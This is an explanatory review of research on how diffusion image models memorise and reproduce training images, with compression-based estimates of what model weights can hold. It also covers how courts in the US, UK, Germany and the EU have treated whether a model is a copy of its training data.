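In *Diffusion Art or Digital Forgery?* (2023), Somepalli and colleagues trained one diffusion model on 300 photographs from CelebA, a collection of celebrities' faces, and another on 3,000. Both models plainly copied their training photographs. The closest matches from an existing model trained on all of CelebA were similar to training photographs but not identical. A model trained on ImageNet showed no detectable copying either, but Stable Diffusion 1.4, trained on a far larger collection, did copy, so a large collection does not by itself prevent copying. Somepalli and colleagues searched only 12 million of Stable Diffusion's roughly 2 billion training images for matches, so they probably missed many copies.

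Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023), in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, searched the same model more systematically. Repeated images are the most likely to be memorised, so they took the captions of the 350,000 most duplicated training images and generated 500 pictures from each, 175 million in total. Different seeds normally give different pictures, so if at least 10 of the 500 were nearly identical, they compared that caption's pictures with the training images. They identified 94 recovered images by a numerical rule, and 109 when they also judged by eye. Even among these heavily duplicated images, only about one caption in 3,200 produced its training image. Most of the recovered images (58%) were photographs of a recognisable person, and the rest were mainly products, logos and posters.

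Imagen, a larger model from Google, returned 23 of its 1,000 most duplicated images. That rate is much higher, but the 1,000 most duplicated images are easier targets than the top 350,000. The difference is clearer for unusual images. Imagen returned 3 of the 500 most unusual images, each of which occurred only once in its training set, while Stable Diffusion returned none of 10,000. A caption can apparently make a model reproduce a rare image that it would almost never generate unprompted.

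For a more controlled experiment, Nasr and colleagues trained 16 models on CIFAR-10, each on a random half of the 50,000 training images, and generated about a million pictures in total. These included copies of 1,280 different training images, or 2.6% of the collection. A million pictures from a single model, the one Ho and colleagues released, included copies of only 232 training images, and another public model copied 301. Removing 5,275 near-duplicates from CIFAR-10 before training reduced the number of copied images from 1,280 to 986, so duplication explains only part of the copying.

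The 232 copies are consistent with the code lengths that Ho and colleagues reported, because a few hundred strongly memorised images could account for much of their model's small reduction in code length on its training set.

### How close a copy has to be

Extraction is usually lossy. Stable Diffusion can rarely reproduce a training photograph exactly, because its autoencoder adds errors. The number of recovered images therefore depends on how much distortion researchers accept.

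Nasr and colleagues measured the root-mean-square difference between two images on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. The table shows their figures converted to PSNR.

| Comparison | Difference | PSNR |
|---|---|---|
| An image and its JPEG at quality 50 | 0.02 | 34 dB |
| A portrait of the evangelist Ann Graham Lotz and its extracted copy | 0.031 | 30 dB |
| Upper limit for the closest copies they show | 0.05 | 26 dB |
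| Upper limit for counting an image as extracted | 0.15 | 16.5 dB |

The best copies are about as accurate as a heavily compressed JPEG. The limit for counting an image as extracted is much looser, at a difference of 0.15, or 38 brightness levels out of 255. This limit still excludes pictures that merely show the same person. For example, Stable Diffusion can generate a recognisable picture of Barack Obama, but the one Nasr and colleagues tested differed from every training image by more than 0.3.

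Other definitions accept partial copies. Somepalli and colleagues count a picture as a replication if it contains an object, in the foreground or background, that appears identically in a training image. A generated street with a car from one photograph and a tree from another would therefore count, even if it matched neither photograph as a whole. Di, Lu and colleagues also point out in *Demystifying Foreground-Background Memorization in Diffusion Models* that tests for complete copies miss copying in small regions. A picture can also share a photograph's layout but differ in its details, or share only its style. Somepalli and colleagues exclude style from their definition because judgements of it are too subjective.

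Majhi and Bagchi (2026), in *The Null Is the Hard Part*, show how much the result depends on the definition of a copy. They used MemBench, a set of captions known to make Stable Diffusion 1.4 reproduce training images. MemBench had 1,826 captions for the 61 original images still available online, and they generated one picture from each caption. Only 39 of the pictures (2.1%) were pixel-level copies, and these reproduced just 5 images. Most of the other matches were in layout.

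To detect looser copies, they used SSCD, a network trained to recognise altered copies of an image. Its similarity score is 1 for identical images. For comparison, they also scored pictures generated from the captions of non-memorised images.

| Rule for counting an image as memorised | Images, out of 61 |
|---|---|
| At least one pixel-level copy | 5 |
| Median similarity unusually high compared with non-memorised images | 36 |
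| At least one picture with similarity above 0.5 | 39 |
| Highest similarity unusually high compared with non-memorised images | 46 |

Every row uses the same weights. The rule based on the highest similarity finds more images than the rule based on the median because the model reproduces some images only occasionally. A layout takes far fewer bits to store than a pixel-level copy, so 46 images that count as memorised under this rule may represent less stored information than 46 near-perfect copies from the 2023 study.

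Stable Diffusion 2 sometimes stores a template, a layout that many training images share, instead of a single photograph. Majhi and Bagchi tested captions linked to this kind of copying and found that 1,184 of 1,576 generated pictures copied some image on their list of candidates. When they compared each picture only with the training image that belonged to its caption, none counted as a copy. A template falls between a memorised image and a regularity of the whole collection, because storing it once saves bits on every image that uses it.

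### Why the same model can give different counts

Ordinary sampling may miss an image that the model stores but rarely generates. Sharma and Martiniani (2026) searched for such images without captions in *Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models*. They started from an unrelated picture or pure noise, then repeatedly added noise and used the model to remove it, for up to 10,000 rounds. In one run with Stable Diffusion 1.4, the output remained a room with a yellow chair for more than 2,000 rounds, then changed to a room with a white couch.

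Although the noise had destroyed almost the entire picture, the same furniture reappeared in these rooms each time, while the artwork on the walls changed. A reverse image search found both rooms on shopping websites, where sellers paste different artworks into the same photograph of a room. The model had stored the part that many images shared and varied the rest. The starting picture was unrelated to either room, so the information about the furniture must have come from the weights.

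Sharma and Martiniani also tested whether a picture would last after they removed its caption. The portrait of Ann Graham Lotz lasted another 1,000 rounds in four out of five runs. With the caption "Abbey Road album cover", the model produced pictures on the right theme but never the actual cover, and the theme disappeared within a few rounds after they removed the caption. Recognising a famous subject in the output is therefore weak evidence that the model has memorised a particular picture of it.

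Repeated noising can increase the number of copies. Verma, Dileep and colleagues (2026), in *Early Signatures of Memorization in Diffusion Models*, applied it to a model trained on small greyscale photographs of faces. Only 0.1% of the model's ordinary samples were copies, but after 500 rounds more than 30% were. Some runs instead settled on pictures that matched no single training image, especially with models early in training, so a picture that keeps coming back still has to be compared with the training set.

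Copies can also come out damaged. To make a picture fit its caption better, image generators usually exaggerate the difference between the noise estimates made with and without the caption. For a memorised image this difference is already very large, so exaggerating it makes the denoising steps overshoot. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Broken Memories* that Stable Diffusion 1's default sampling method often gives memorised pictures visibly broken details, while another method can produce normal-looking pictures from the same captions. Nasr and colleagues used a faster, less accurate form of the default method, so they may have missed some memorised images because the copies were too damaged to pass their test.

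### A caption as a compressed file

Stable Diffusion's text encoder accepts 77 tokens, which are words or parts of words. Two of them mark the start and end of the text, leaving 75 for the caption. The vocabulary has 49,408 entries, so each token takes at most log₂ 49,408 = 15.6 bits. The longest possible caption and a 32-bit seed together take

75 × 15.6 + 32 ≈ 1,200 bits

This is 150 bytes, or 0.0046 bits per pixel (bpp) for a 512 by 512 picture.

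The captions that return training images are shorter. *Memorization In Stable Diffusion Is Unexpectedly Driven by CLIP Embeddings* (Kim and No, 2026) reports that all previously known ones have fewer than 40 tokens, or about 620 bits. Ann Graham Lotz's name is enough to return her portrait. The seed needs few bits too. Nasr and colleagues would have flagged an image only if at least one seed in 50 returned it. At that rate, Ana can try seeds in order and send the position of the first that works, which takes about 7 bits on average. Ana could therefore send Ben the portrait at 30 dB in roughly 100 bits.

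An ordinary photograph can't be sent this way. Even CADC uses about 3,000 bits for a Kodak photograph, and Text+Sketch put objects in the wrong positions when it sent only a caption. In 100 bits, Ana could tell Ben that a portrait shows a smiling woman against a dark background, but not what her face looks like. For Ann Graham Lotz's portrait, the weights must contain that missing information.

However, not all of the missing information comes from memorisation, because any good model of photographs knows roughly how a face looks. The number of bits due to memorisation is

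M(x) = L_without(x | c) − L_with(x | c)

Here c is the caption, and L_without and L_with are the code lengths under models trained without and with image x. Both must reach the same distortion. Suppose the model trained without the portrait needed 15,000 bits in addition to the caption, while the model trained with it needed 7 bits to choose the seed. Memorisation would then supply almost 15,000 bits, or nearly 2 kilobytes. Using JPEG instead of the model trained without the portrait would give a larger number, but that number would also include savings from regularities that JPEG doesn't use.

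The caption seems to work more like an address than a description. The text encoder turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers), and the vector for the end marker summarises the whole caption. Stable Diffusion 1.4 fills unused positions by repeating the end marker, so a short caption gives the image generator dozens of near-copies of this summary. Kim and No tested 458 captions of memorised images. When they blanked out the vectors for the words, the new pictures still resembled the original output, with an average SSCD similarity of 0.42. When they blanked out the end marker and its repeats instead, the similarity fell to 0.04.

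Stable Diffusion 2.1 does not repeat the end marker in this way, and Kim and No found that it makes far fewer exact copies. That supports their explanation, although version 2.1 also has a different text encoder.

If a caption acts as an address for a stored image, changing the caption can prevent the model from reproducing the image without removing it from the weights. When Majhi and Bagchi inserted four random tokens into each MemBench caption, the number of images that passed their median test fell from 36 to 11, although the model had not changed. Filtering or altering prompts may therefore reduce copying without reducing how much information the model stores.

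### Comparing with a model that never saw the image

A simple calculation shows when chance could explain a match. Suppose a model that never saw an image gives all of its near-copies a combined probability of 2⁻ᴿ. The expected number of near-copies among N generated pictures is then

N × 2⁻ᴿ

For a detailed portrait, R might be in the thousands, so a chance match among the 175 million pictures from Stable Diffusion (about 2²⁷) is practically impossible. But for a tiny picture of plain blue sky, R might be only 20, and a million pictures (about 2²⁰) would be expected to include one near-copy without any memorisation.

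When Nasr and colleagues counted every generated image within a distance of 0.05 of a CIFAR-10 training image as a copy, nearly all of the matches were blue skies and green landscapes. They therefore accepted a match only if the generated image was unusually close to one training image compared with its distances to the 50 nearest. A generated blue sky fails this test because it is about equally close to many training images, while a copy of a particular car passes.

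Captions cause a similar problem, because a picture generated from a caption should resemble the photograph that the caption describes. Majhi and Bagchi generated pictures from the captions of 2,365 training images that the model had not memorised, then checked whether each picture was closer to its source photograph than to random photographs. This test wrongly identified 596 of the training images as memorised. The median and maximum tests in the earlier table avoid this error by comparing each suspected image with non-memorised images and their own captions. When Majhi and Bagchi applied the median test to groups of non-memorised images, it wrongly identified any as memorised in only 2 of 20,000 trials.

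The most direct control is to compare models trained with and without the image. Nasr and colleagues did this with CIFAR-10. For each of 100 images, they hid the left half, had a model fill it in 5,000 times, and used an automatic score to choose the ten best attempts. They did this with models that had trained on the image and models that had not. Both kinds of model could use the visible half, for example to continue the outline of a bird. But the models that had trained on the image restored the hidden half much more accurately, and that difference must come from memorisation.

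The same approach can detect training images that a model never reproduces. Nasr and colleagues compared each image's denoising error in models trained with and without it, then used these errors to guess whether a new model had trained on the image. They correctly identified 71% of the training images while wrongly identifying 1% of the others. Most training images therefore leave a trace in the weights, although the earlier experiment recovered copies of only 2.6%. Recognising an image takes much less information than reproducing it, so a small difference in denoising error may be enough to show that a photograph was in the training set without allowing anyone to recover its details.

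The masked-pixel experiment in *A Minimal Masked Diffusion Language Model as an Associative Memory* shows why the number of bits supplied matters. Models trained on small subsets of CIFAR-10 received 5% of an image's values, or about 1,200 bits, the same as Stable Diffusion's longest caption. Because a CIFAR-10 image has only 1,024 pixels, this is 1.2 bits per pixel, compared with 0.0046 for the caption. Ho and colleagues' model, which memorised very little on average, needed only 368 well-chosen bits to reconstruct a picture with a typical error of 12 brightness levels.

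Randomly chosen pixel values describe an image less efficiently than those 368 bits, and models trained on larger subsets restored the images less well. Memorisation is therefore a likely explanation, but trying to restore held-out images from 5% of their values would show how much it contributed.

### Auditing a model by compression

Prompting a model with captions is an unreliable test of memorisation because small changes to a caption can stop a stored image from appearing. A compression test can instead look for the shortest input, whatever its wording, that makes the model reproduce the image. *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression* introduced this idea for language models, counting a passage as memorised if some prompt much shorter than the passage makes the model produce it.

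*MAGIC* (Dhanuka, Aithal and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to diffusion models. It replaces the caption with a learned embedding, a short list of numbers that an optimisation program adjusts until the model reproduces the target image as closely as possible. If a short embedding gives an accurate copy, the rest of the information about the image must have come from the weights. The paper reports that this method detects memorised images over 20% more accurately than existing methods and is more robust.

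The embedding has to be short, because a long one can store the picture by itself. Saglietti, Giammanco and colleagues (2026), in *From Gist to Verbatim*, left Stable Diffusion 2.1 unchanged and trained eight vectors of 1,024 numbers to reproduce one chosen picture. Most of their target pictures were generated by the model itself, so they were not training images, but the model still produced close copies of them from any seed.

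Eight such vectors contain 8,192 numbers. At 16 bits each, they take up 16 kilobytes, or 0.5 bpp for a 512 by 512 picture. That is more than 100 times the size of the longest caption, and enough for an ordinary codec to send a recognisable photograph. Reproducing an image from an embedding this large is therefore not evidence that the model has memorised the image. A single vector, at 0.06 bpp, captured the subject of the picture but did not produce an exact copy within the same training time.

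The length of the search also matters. In Saglietti and colleagues' experiments, the embedding first made the model produce varied pictures of the right subject, and reproducing the exact appearance took roughly 20 times as many training steps. The audit in *Finding DoRI* (2025) therefore limits the search to 50 steps. For non-memorised images, the search raised the average similarity from 0.17 to 0.48, but none of the results counted as a copy. It easily recovered memorised images, even from models in which researchers had removed selected weights to suppress them. Those models still contained the images, although the original captions no longer produced them.

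A full measurement would require counting the bits in the embedding and repeating the search on a model trained without the image. If the model trained on the image needed an embedding of 2,000 bits and the other needed 12,000 for an equally accurate copy, memorisation would have reduced the embedding by 10,000 bits. Nasr and colleagues put the cost of training a single large diffusion model in the millions of dollars, so this comparison is practical mainly for small models. For large models, auditors must rely on similar images that the model has not memorised, as Majhi and Bagchi did.

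## Whether a trained model is a compressed copy of its training set

In lawsuits against AI companies, the two sides disagree about what a trained model contains, and neither side's description fits all the evidence. Stable Diffusion can reproduce some of its training photographs nearly intact, and some plaintiffs conclude from this that a trained model is its whole training set in compressed form. The companies often answer that a model contains only general patterns.

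### The argument that training is copying

A diffusion model's training objective comes from a bound on the number of bits it needs to encode the training images, and a network that reached the lowest possible error would generate only copies of them. Marion and Wu contrast diffusion models, which can't both fit every training example and do well on new ones, with image classifiers, which can. On this view, a working image generator is an incomplete compressed copy of its training set because training stopped early, and the training photographs it reproduces are the ones it had finished memorizing.

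Emad Mostaque, who headed Stability AI when it released Stable Diffusion, described the model in similar terms in 2022. He said the company had taken 100 terabytes of data, 2 billion images, and "squished it down to a 2–4 gigabyte file". Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, take the remark from *Andersen v. Stability AI*, a complaint by a group of artists against the company.

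Authors suing Anthropic over its language models made the same argument at a hearing in May 2025. Their lawyers, explaining their expert's view, compared training to lossy compression and said the model was "actually just repeating over and over the training data".

Cooper and Grimmelmann (2024) make the most careful version of the argument in *The Files Are in the Computer*, and it covers only memorised training data. They define a piece of training data as memorised if a near-exact copy of a substantial part of it can be reconstructed from the model. They argue that the model is then a copy of that piece in the sense of US copyright law, and that the copy exists from training onward, even if nobody ever enters a prompt that brings it out. They also state that much of what models learn is not memorisation, so their argument doesn't make a model a copy of its whole training set.

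In a popular comparison, the writer Ted Chiang called ChatGPT a blurry JPEG of the web. Cooper and Grimmelmann reply that the JPEG is blurrier in some places than others, and that the memorised parts are sharp or nearly so.

### What a codec has to do

The law professor Matthew Sag, in *The Fallacy of Compression*, accepts that training is compression as computer scientists use the word, but objects to what other people take it to mean. A JPEG or MP3 encoder follows fixed rules to discard the same kinds of detail from every file, leaving a usable version of each picture or song. Memorisation in language models is uneven and hard to predict, so one memorised work is no evidence that the model has memorised the others equally well. Sag regards talk of compression as a way to avoid investigating what a model has memorised.

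An experiment by Lemley, Cooper and others shows how uneven memorisation can be. Given a short passage from the opening of the first Harry Potter book, Meta's language model Llama 3.1 70B produced nearly all of the book's 304 pages, with a 99.2% match to the original. The same procedure, tried with prompts of various lengths on Richard Kadrey's novel *Sandman Slim*, which was also in Llama's training data, produced only new text in a similar style.

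A codec has to return any stored image on request. Stable Diffusion can return a few training images from a caption and a seed, but it needs a separate file for each of the others. Compressing all 2 billion training images with DiffC at 600 bytes each would produce 1.2 terabytes of files, and decoding them would also require the 1.9 GB of weights. The decoded images would still contain a lot of invented detail. The compressed form of the training set is the files and weights together, and the weights make up less than 0.2% of it.

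Lemley and Cooper likewise write that a model that predicts its data well can serve as a compressor without being an archive from which anyone could retrieve every training item. But they criticise Sag for rejecting the word "compression" over its everyday associations. In their view, the technical meaning helps explain why a model keeps some works in great detail and only the general character of others.

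Uneven storage is also expected from a compressor with very little space, which gains most by storing the images that occur most often. JPEG involves no such trade-off between images, because it compresses each one separately and can make the file as large as necessary.

Calling a model a compressor does not settle whether it has learned from its training set or copied it. *I am, myself, a lossy compression*, a paper by Princeton researchers, argues that lossy compression gives language models both their approximate recall of training text and their ability to deal with new questions. A short description of many items has to use the patterns they share, and those patterns also apply to new items.

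### A byte or two per image

By Mostaque's figures, the 2 billion original images take up 100 terabytes, an average of 50 kilobytes each. The model is 2 to 4 gigabytes, which leaves 1 to 2 bytes per image.

Figures from researchers outside the company are similar. Vonderfecht and Liu report that Stable Diffusion 1.5 has 943 million weights, and Somepalli and colleagues report that version 1.4 was trained on roughly 2 billion images. Dividing the size of the weights by the number of images gives about 0.94 bytes per image at 2 bytes per weight, or 1.9 at 4 bytes per weight.

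A byte can distinguish 256 possibilities. If the weights did nothing else, they could record which of about 256 broad kinds of picture each training image belonged to. Rate-distortion theory makes the point more exact. Storing N independent images within an average distortion D takes at least N · R(D) bits, even if the decoder already has the true distribution of images. A model of S bits can therefore hold the whole set only if

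R(D) ≤ S / N

With 2-byte weights, the right-hand side is about 7.5 bits. CADC, one of the codecs that compress photographs the most, uses about 3,000 bits per photograph, even though its decoder already contains a version of Stable Diffusion.

Repeated images loosen the limit a little, because the model has to store each one only once. But even if every image occurred ten times, the model would have only 10 to 20 bytes for each distinct image, far too little for a recognisable copy.

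However, a single image can take up more space than the average. If each copy takes b bytes, the number of copies that fit is the size of the weights in bytes divided by b. For 1.9 GB of weights, this gives the following upper limits.

| Size of each copy | Number that would fit | Share of 2 billion images |
|---|---|---|
| 370 bytes, as in CADC's files | 5.1 million | 0.25% |
| 2 kilobytes | 940,000 | 0.05% |
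| 50 kilobytes, the average original | 38,000 | 0.002% |

The real numbers must be much lower, because the same weights also have to generate pictures of everything else. Yet the 109 images that Nasr and colleagues recovered would take up only 5.5 MB at 50 kB each, or 0.3% of the weights. The weights are therefore too small to contain all of Stable Diffusion's training images, but large enough that they could contain a particular one.

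The defence that a model is too small to contain copies of its training data is clearly weaker for a language model than for an image generator, because text takes up so little space. In *AI as a Compression Problem*, dkg considers a language model with 100 billion weights, which take up 200 GB. An ordinary lossless compressor shrinks *Moby-Dick* to less than 0.4 MB, so the weights would have room for about half a million such novels. The author calls this fuzzy arithmetic, and no model uses all its weights this way.

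### How much a weight can hold

A weight stored in 16 bits may hold less than 16 bits of information about the training data. In *How Much Do Language Models Memorize?* (2025), Morris and colleagues measured the capacity of language models by training them on random data. Random data has no regularities, so a model can predict it better than chance only by memorising it. In these experiments, GPT-style models could memorise about 3.6 bits per weight.

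Lemley and Cooper warn against treating this figure as a general constant, because it comes from small models trained under special conditions. If it did apply to Stable Diffusion 1.5, the weights could hold about 420 MB of memorised data, or 1.7 bits per training image. That would still be enough for more than 8,000 images of 50 kilobytes each.

Gu and colleagues' widest diffusion network could almost fully memorise about 5,000 CIFAR-10 images. Even counted as raw pixels, those images come to only about 0.56 bits per weight. The network might have stored more with longer training.

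Ho and colleagues trained their model in the ordinary way. Its saving of about 92 bits per training image comes to 0.13 bits per weight over all 50,000 images. The model therefore seems to have used only a small part of its capacity for memorising individual images, although the saving in code length may not reflect everything it stored.

### Three claims about what the weights hold

People who disagree about whether a model is a compressed copy are often discussing different claims, and each claim needs its own evidence.

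| Claim | Relevant evidence | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| The weights hold structure that the training images share | File sizes for held-out images | True, because the model shortens the files of images it never trained on |
| The weights and a short file for each image together reproduce the set | File sizes for the training images | True approximately, but almost equally true of held-out images |
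| The weights hold particular images | Extraction, and comparison with a model trained without the image | True of some images, especially repeated ones |

Mostaque's remark describes a file that, by his figures, is too small to hold 2 billion pictures, so it must mostly contain what they have in common. The artists quoted the remark in a lawsuit about particular works, but it is weak evidence that the file contains copies of those works.

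Being able to rebuild the training images from 600-byte files is not evidence that a model's weights are a copy of them. DiffC can encode a photograph taken after training ended in about as many bits as one from the training set, and the weights can't be a copy of a photograph that didn't exist during training.

The claim about particular images needs some limit on what the user may supply. The *New York Times* had sued OpenAI after getting ChatGPT to output its articles. Cooper and Grimmelmann quote the economist Tyler Cowen's joking reply that a toothpick contains the articles too, because someone who measures the right part of it precisely enough and translates the digits into English can find any message.

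The measuring instructions for the toothpick would need about as many bits as the article they pick out from all possible texts of its length, so the toothpick would save nothing. The diffusion model is different because the roughly 100 bits that return the portrait of Ann Graham Lotz are far too few to describe her face, so the rest of the information has to come from the weights.

In *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* (2026), Haviv and colleagues raise the more serious objection that extraction depends too heavily on prompts and prior knowledge to show that the model itself holds a copy. They compare extraction to using a brain scan to reconstruct what a person saw. The scan contains some information about the image, but a recognisable picture appears only after a separate program interprets it.

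Lemley and Cooper answer that extraction uses no separate program, because the model itself generates the output. They add that a properly designed test rules out the prompt as the source. Their argument is convincing for short captions, but less so for long learned embeddings like those of Saglietti and colleagues.

### Rulings in the United States

Under US law, a copy is a material object in which a work is fixed stably enough for someone to perceive or reproduce it, with a machine if necessary. A JPEG qualifies even though it has lost detail and a program must decode it before anyone can see the picture. The form of storage therefore doesn't determine whether a set of weights is a copy.

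In 2023, as Lemley and Cooper report, Judge William Orrick dismissed the artists' claim in *Andersen v. Stability AI* that the model itself was an infringing derivative work. He also told them to explain what they meant by "compressed copies". They amended their complaint, and in August 2024 he allowed their copyright claims against Stability AI to proceed, reasoning that a work could be fixed in the model as a mathematical representation. At this early stage, he decided only that the claim was plausible enough to continue, and the artists still had to prove that the model contained their works.

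According to Lemley and Cooper, the US Copyright Office took the position in its May 2025 report on AI training that model weights are fixed in a tangible medium, so any work they contain is a fixed copy. Lemley and Cooper point out that the Office cited no case in support. This position doesn't settle which works the weights contain, and the Office looked to the model's outputs to decide that. According to Shimabukuro's (2026) summary of the report, the Office saw a strong argument that copying the weights could infringe where the outputs are substantially similar to the training data.

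Lemley and Cooper wrote in 2026 that no US court had yet confronted whether a model is a copy. They expect courts to take a practical approach and find that a model is a copy of a work only where the work is easy to extract. Lemley previously represented Stability AI in *Andersen*, though he and Cooper call the outcome they predict unsatisfying as policy.

Some see randomness as the main legal difficulty, because a JPEG gives the same picture every time, while a model may return a memorised work in some runs and not in others. This difference is smaller than it looks for diffusion models. The same caption and seed will normally produce the same picture on the same software and hardware, so the seed can be counted as part of the compressed file.

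Lemley told The Atlantic, for *AI's Memorization Crisis* (2026), that he wasn't sure whether a model contains a copy of a book or a set of instructions for making one on the fly. The two are hard to tell apart in terms of information, because a JPEG file is also a set of instructions for making a picture. But the legal difference could be large. If the weights are a copy, everyone who downloads them makes another copy, even if no user ever asks for the work, and a court could order the model destroyed.

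### Getty Images v Stability AI

Getty Images, which licenses photographs, sued Stability AI in London. During the trial, it dropped its claim about the training because it had no evidence that the training took place in the UK (Tobitt, 2025). It still argued that the finished model, Stable Diffusion, was an "infringing copy", which UK law forbids importing or distributing. Getty reasoned that making the weights would have infringed its copyright if Stability AI had made them in the UK (Adde, 2026).

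In November 2025, Mrs Justice Joanna Smith rejected Getty's claim that Stability AI's model was an infringing copy. She accepted that something intangible, such as a model, could be an infringing copy, but only if it contained or reproduced the work (Mondaq, *Getty fails in the UK courts in its (secondary) copyright infringement claims*). It wasn't enough that Stability AI had copied photographs while making the model. *Copyright infringement and AI insights from Stability AI v Getty* (Sookman, 2025) quotes her finding that the weights "have never contained or stored an infringing copy". She described them as purely the product of patterns and features learnt in training.

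The judgment in Getty's case includes a statement that a single training image has only a limited impact on the weights. This is consistent with the small average saving in Ho and colleagues' model. It is less true of heavily repeated images, some of which Nasr and colleagues recovered from Stable Diffusion 1.4. Their results show that it is too broad to describe the weights as only general patterns, but they don't show that the weights held any of the photographs in Getty's case.

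Getty received permission to appeal in December 2025. Tobitt reports that Getty now argues that an "infringing copy" need not be an actual copy. If that argument succeeds, a model could infringe even if nobody could recover a photograph from it, and the storage budget would be irrelevant to the case. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* (2026) announced the Court of Appeal hearing.

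### GEMA v OpenAI and GEMA v Suno

A week after the London judgment, the Munich Regional Court reached a different result in a case about song lyrics. GEMA, which collects royalties for German composers and songwriters, had shown that OpenAI's models returned lyrics in response to very simple prompts, such as a request for the words of a named song. The court held that memorisation inside the model was itself an act of reproduction, in addition to the reproduction in the answer (Meese, 2025, *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI for unauthorised reproduction*).

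OpenAI argued that GEMA had to identify specific data in the model. Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)* reports that the court rejected this argument because both sides agreed that OpenAI had trained on the lyrics, and the lyrics were too long and complex for the model to have reproduced them by coincidence. The same reasoning rules out chance matches in extraction experiments.

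The law firm CMS adds that the court considered it irrelevant that the lyrics existed only as probability values spread over many weights, since the model could output them in recognisable form. OpenAI's defence also relied on an exception in German law that allows copying for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections. The court held that the exception did not cover memorisation, because the model had stored the lyrics themselves and not merely abstract information about them. Lemley and Cooper report that the decision is under appeal.

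The same court ruled against the music generator Suno in July 2026, in a case concerning six sample compositions. It again found reproduction through memorisation in the model, and Rath (2026) reports in *Klage der Gema* that it ordered the company to pay damages. According to The Freelance's *German court finds 'AI' outfit liable for copyright* (2026), the judges compared the model's storage to lossy encoding such as JPEG and MP3. The comparison is reasonable for songs that users can extract from the model, but it would be misleading for the rest of the training set, for the reasons Sag gives.

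The Freelance, a journalists' union newsletter, describes the Suno ruling as directly contradicting the one in *Getty*. The courts do disagree about how to describe a model, but they also had different questions to answer. In Munich, GEMA could point to particular works that the model reproduced on request. In London, Getty's case rested on how Stability AI had made the model, and the judge did not have to decide the status of a photograph that users could demonstrably recover from it.

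The Court of Justice of the European Union could settle the question for EU members, but its first case on generative AI may not. In *Like Company v Google*, a Hungarian court asked it whether training a language model on news articles reproduces them. On 3 November 2026, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advises the Court, recommended that it not answer the questions about training, because nothing showed that Google had trained its models on Like Company's articles. He discusses those questions anyway, including the status of the trained model, but warns that some of his views on them are provisional (*Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, 2026). The Court doesn't have to follow his advice. If it does, courts in Germany and elsewhere in the EU will have to keep deciding what the weights contain without a binding answer from the Court.
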